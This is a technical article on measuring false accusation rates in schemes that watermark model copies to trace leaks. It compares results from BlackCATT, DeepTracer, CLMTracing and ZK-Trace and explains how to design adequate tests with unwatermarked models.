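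The limit also holds for unwatermarked models if innocent stations' rows stay secret. Unlike BlackCATT's limit, it covers all the stations at once, but it applies to only one investigation. To keep the total risk at 1 in 1,000 over 100 investigations, the developer would have to limit the risk in each to 1 in 100,000, which would raise the initial threshold from 101 to 122. The developer would also have to keep the scores secret, because someone who could submit one model after another and see the results might learn enough about an innocent station's row to build a model that matches it.

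## What false positive rates have been measured?

A tracing code limits false accusations only if innocent users' marks are independent of the suspect model's answers. To check this, a developer can run the complete tracing test on models that never carried the developer's watermarks and count the accusations. Few tracing papers report such a test. The most informative test used 250 unwatermarked models and 60 users, and produced an accusation for 8.4% of the models at a deliberately low threshold.

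### BlackCATT and 250 unrelated models

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues normally allow a one-in-a-million probability, $\varepsilon$, of falsely accusing each innocent user. They saw no false positives at this setting, but nearly all of their experiments used leaked or merged copies. Errors that rare would not show up in a few hundred trials, so they raised $\varepsilon$ to 10% for a separate test. With their settings for 100 classes, this lowers the threshold after 250 queries from about 313 points to 66.

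The unwatermarked models were ResNet-18 networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs, the same design and task as the watermarked copies. Each started from new random weights and trained for 100 passes through the full dataset. The researchers queried all 250 with the trigger set made for 60 users. They also tested leaked copies at the same setting, to measure how often a copy was attributed to a user who had not leaked it.

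| Suspect model | 20 users | 40 users | 60 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two merged copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five merged copies | 1.0% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Unwatermarked model | Not tested | Not tested | 8.4% |

The 8.4% is 21 of the 250 models. Given sampling error alone, the true rate for such models could be between about 5% and 13%.

The rates for leaked copies are probably lower because the developer stops as soon as any user's total exceeds the threshold. When a copy gives all its user's labels, that user's total rises by eight or nine points per query here and exceeds the threshold after about six queries, before an innocent user's total is likely to. An unwatermarked model has no leaker whose total would end the test early, so innocent users' totals can drift for all 250 queries. A low wrong-user rate therefore doesn't mean that the wrong-model rate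 is low, even for the same scheme and threshold.

The 8.4% is the share of models that led to any accusation, while the theoretical limit of 10% applies to each user separately. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues describe the 8.4% as close to that limit, but the comparable figure is the average per user, which is 0.14% (21 accusations in 250 tests, spread over 60 users). The theoretical limit for all 60 users together would be 600%, which is no constraint because the share of models can't exceed 100%.

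The measured rate is better compared with the rate expected if the labels and answers were independent. Under that assumption, a rough calculation with the scheme's settings puts each user's probability of being falsely accused on the order of 1 in 1,000, which gives about a 6% chance that at least one of 60 users is falsely accused. The measured rate is compatible with that, which supports the researchers' view that independence is a reasonable approximation even though the server adjusts the trigger images to suit the users' labels.

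But the experiment used only one trigger set and one set of user labels, and Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues do not report how the 21 accusations were distributed among users. If they were against 21 different users, chance is a good explanation. If most were against one user, that user's labels probably matched features that all 250 networks had learned from the same photographs, and every new model of this kind would put the same person at risk of a false accusation.

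### Tests that found no matches

*DeepTracer* reports a watermark success rate of 0% on unwatermarked classifiers for Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These classifiers had the same designs as the watermarked ones, and the threshold was 20%. This tests ownership with one watermark, so it doesn't measure how often users would be wrongly accused.

The 0% is also partly due to the scheme's trigger filter. Before filtering, the success rate was 0.07%, which is a more useful figure. Choosing the source classes and target label carefully, instead of at random, had lowered the rate on unwatermarked models by 4.39 percentage points.

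*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to tracing, with a scheme for language models that write computer code. The developer trains each copy to answer certain nonsense inputs with a meaningless string, such as "giwhabbfne", and the paper proposes giving each user a different string. To test a model, the developer sends it ten of these inputs and counts a match if the string appears even once in the responses, which is the lowest possible threshold.

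The researchers tested three unwatermarked models: Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, and StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, with 7 billion each. None produced the string. The researchers had made their watermarked copies from these public models, so the test covers an important kind of model that shouldn't be attributed to any user. But it covers only three models, and it didn't check any model against many users' strings.

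The randomness of the string is stronger evidence than the three tests. Suppose the ten responses contain 1,000 different ten-letter sequences. If the developer drew a user's ten lowercase letters at random, the probability that they match one of these sequences is at most $1{,}000/26^{10}$. Even with 10,000 users, the overall false accusation rate would be about 1 in 14 million, whatever code the model writes.

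The false accusation rate also depends on the length of the string. Zhang and colleagues also embedded five-letter strings successfully, and present this as evidence that the scheme can support many users. With five letters, 1,000 sequences and 10,000 users, the same calculation gives a false accusation rate of 57%. A random string could easily be part of an ordinary variable name, which would count as proof of a leak if one appearance were enough.

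Other measurements for language models either cover only ownership, like the match rate for Chain & Hash, or come from watermarked copies, like the scores for EmbTracker.

### Verification leakage

Many tracing papers report how well one user's copy scores on other users' triggers, sometimes called verification leakage. Like the gap that Xu and colleagues report, this score shows whether the developer can tell the copies apart, but not how an unwatermarked model would score.

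Training a watermark into a copy changes how it responds to other unusual inputs, so leakage can be lower than an unwatermarked model's match rate. In the photo app example, user 3's copy learned to output "cat" for handwritten threes, and it might then output "cat" for nearly all handwritten digits. The other users' triggers have different target classes, so the copy would score close to zero on them, and the developer would report almost no leakage. A stranger's classifier without this training could still output "horse" for 92 of user 7's 100 sevens.

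Leakage can also exceed the match rate of an unwatermarked model. Zhang and colleagues tested an older watermark called IF-dialogue by giving watermarked copies nonsense strings that were not their triggers. The copies produced the watermark output for 98% of the strings on Phi-1 and all of them on StarCoder2 and CodeLlama, while the original models never did. If every user had the same preset output, such a copy would match almost every user.

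Zhang and colleagues call this a false activation rate, and their own watermark had a rate of 0%. They measured it to test whether a thief could discover and remove the watermark by trying similar inputs. Of their false activation rates, only those for the three original models are false positive rates for unwatermarked models.

Averaging leakage over users can also hide a high score for one innocent user. If a copy scores 100% for that user and 0% for nine others, the average is only 10%, but the developer needs just one high score to accuse someone. Karim and colleagues warn about this in their evaluation of ZK-Trace. They read each station's identity mark from the shared model and compared it with all the stations' marks. With 40 stations, the average agreement with other stations' marks was 50% on both datasets, the level expected by chance. Agreement with the right mark was also similar,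 at 76% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on the satellite data. Yet the closest mark was the right one for every station on CIFAR-10 and for only 87% of stations on the satellite data.

The highest score for an innocent user also tends to rise with the number of users. When Karim and colleagues read the secret rows in leaked copies, the best-matching innocent station matched about 70% of the bits when there were ten stations and about 75% when there were 40. Average leakage would not increase in this way.

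One of their attacks gives an idea of what happens when a mark is absent. They trained a new network to imitate the shared model (distillation), which erased the identity marks. Agreement with the right mark fell to about 50%, and choosing the closest mark was correct about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten stations. This experiment tested the public identity marks, not the secret rows that ZK-Trace uses to trace leaks.

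### What zero errors prove

Suppose a developer tests $n$ independent unwatermarked models and accuses nobody. If the true false accusation rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that would make the result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. The approximation is good once $n$ is more than about 30.

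| Models tested without a false accusation | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Testing three code models and finding no match would not rule out a false match rate above one half, if there were no other evidence. Finding no match among a hundred models would support an upper limit of about 3%. Confirming a rate of one in a million by observation alone would take about three million models without a match.

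Each model counts as one trial, however many triggers the developer sends it, and variants of the same model aren't independent trials. Suppose a developer tests 100 unwatermarked models made by fine-tuning ten public models in ten ways each. If fine-tuning hardly changes the answers to the triggers, the developer has effectively tested only ten models, and the upper limit on the false positive rate is 26% instead of 3%.

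Karim and colleagues accused no innocent station in 880 tests. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the rate of wrong-user errors would be 0.34%. But the 880 models came from only 16 training runs, each of which supplied ten copies and the 45 possible averages of two copies. If the results within a run were completely dependent, the limit would be 17%, so the actual limit is somewhere between the two. ZK-Trace's calculated limit assumes that innocent stations' rows are independent of the recovered bits, and Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't prove this.

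Image watermarks are much easier to test at scale because developers can use existing photographs, as Fernandez and colleagues did for Stable Signature.

### Checking a formula where errors are common

BlackCATT's test suggests a practical way to check the formula without training millions of models. A developer can lower the threshold until the formula predicts frequent false positives, then see whether the observed rate matches the prediction. If it matches at several thresholds, the formula is more credible at the strict threshold used for real accusations.

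Extrapolating can still fail if a few models behave differently from the rest. Suppose 99% of unwatermarked models give answers unrelated to the users' labels, but 1% respond to features in the trigger images and score very highly for one user. A sample of 250 models would include two or three of these. At BlackCATT's lowered threshold, they would be hard to notice among 21 accusations. At the strict threshold, they would cause almost all the errors, and the true overall rate would be about 1%, nearly 170 times the calculated limit of 60 in a million for 60 users.

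Reporting each model's highest score would help expose this problem. Twenty-one scores just above 66 would look like chance, while 19 near 66 and two above 300 would not. The scores would also let readers calculate the error rate at any threshold.

### Designing a sufficient test

The developer should include every kind of innocent model that it could plausibly encounter, because each can produce false matches for a different reason.

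| Unwatermarked model | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the same task, with the same design | Triggers that suggest a user's labels to any similar network |
| Trained from scratch with other designs and data | A threshold that works for only one kind of model |
| Fine-tuned from the same public model as the developer's | Matches due to shared weights |
| The developer's own model from before watermarking | Matches due to common ancestry |
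| The averaged model on a federated server | Leftover traces of users' marks |
| Watermarked by another developer with the same method | A general tendency to react to unusual inputs |
| Pruned or retrained versions of these models | One answer for nearly every trigger |

Some unwatermarked models take almost no extra work to obtain. ZK-Trace, for example, starts federated training from an unwatermarked network, so a developer could run the tracing test on that network before adding any watermarks. BlackCATT embeds the watermark from early in training, so the developer would have to train a separate model without it.

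The developer should choose the threshold, number of queries and stopping rule before looking at the results. It should then run the complete procedure, including any ownership check, and count how many models lead to at least one accusation. Counting each comparison with a user separately would make errors look rarer. BlackCATT's false positive rate, for example, would drop from 8.4% to 0.14%.

Counting false accusations separately for each user would show whether a few people bear most of the risk. The developer should also report a separate rate for each kind of model. If 270 models trained from scratch led to no accusations and 30 models based on Llama-2-7B led to six, the combined rate would be 2%, but the rate for the Llama models would be 20%.

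One set of users' keys may produce unusually few or unusually many false positives, so the test should cover several sets. FedTracker's tables are random, so a developer can draw new ones and retest the same models in seconds. BlackCATT needs a new training run for each set of keys because the server adjusts the images to the labels. For a scheme like this, testing five training runs on 60 models each would be more informative than testing one run on 300.

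A developer who wants to claim an overall false positive rate below 1% needs to test about 300 independent models without a false accusation. With one false accusation among $n$ models, the upper limit on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim would require about 475 models. The developer should choose the number of models beforehand, since adding models until the limit is low enough would make the stated confidence too high.

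Finally, the developer needs to test leaked copies, including fine-tuned, pruned and merged ones, at the same threshold. It also needs to report missed leaks and wrong-user errors separately. Otherwise, a rule that never accused anyone would pass with a false accusation rate of zero.
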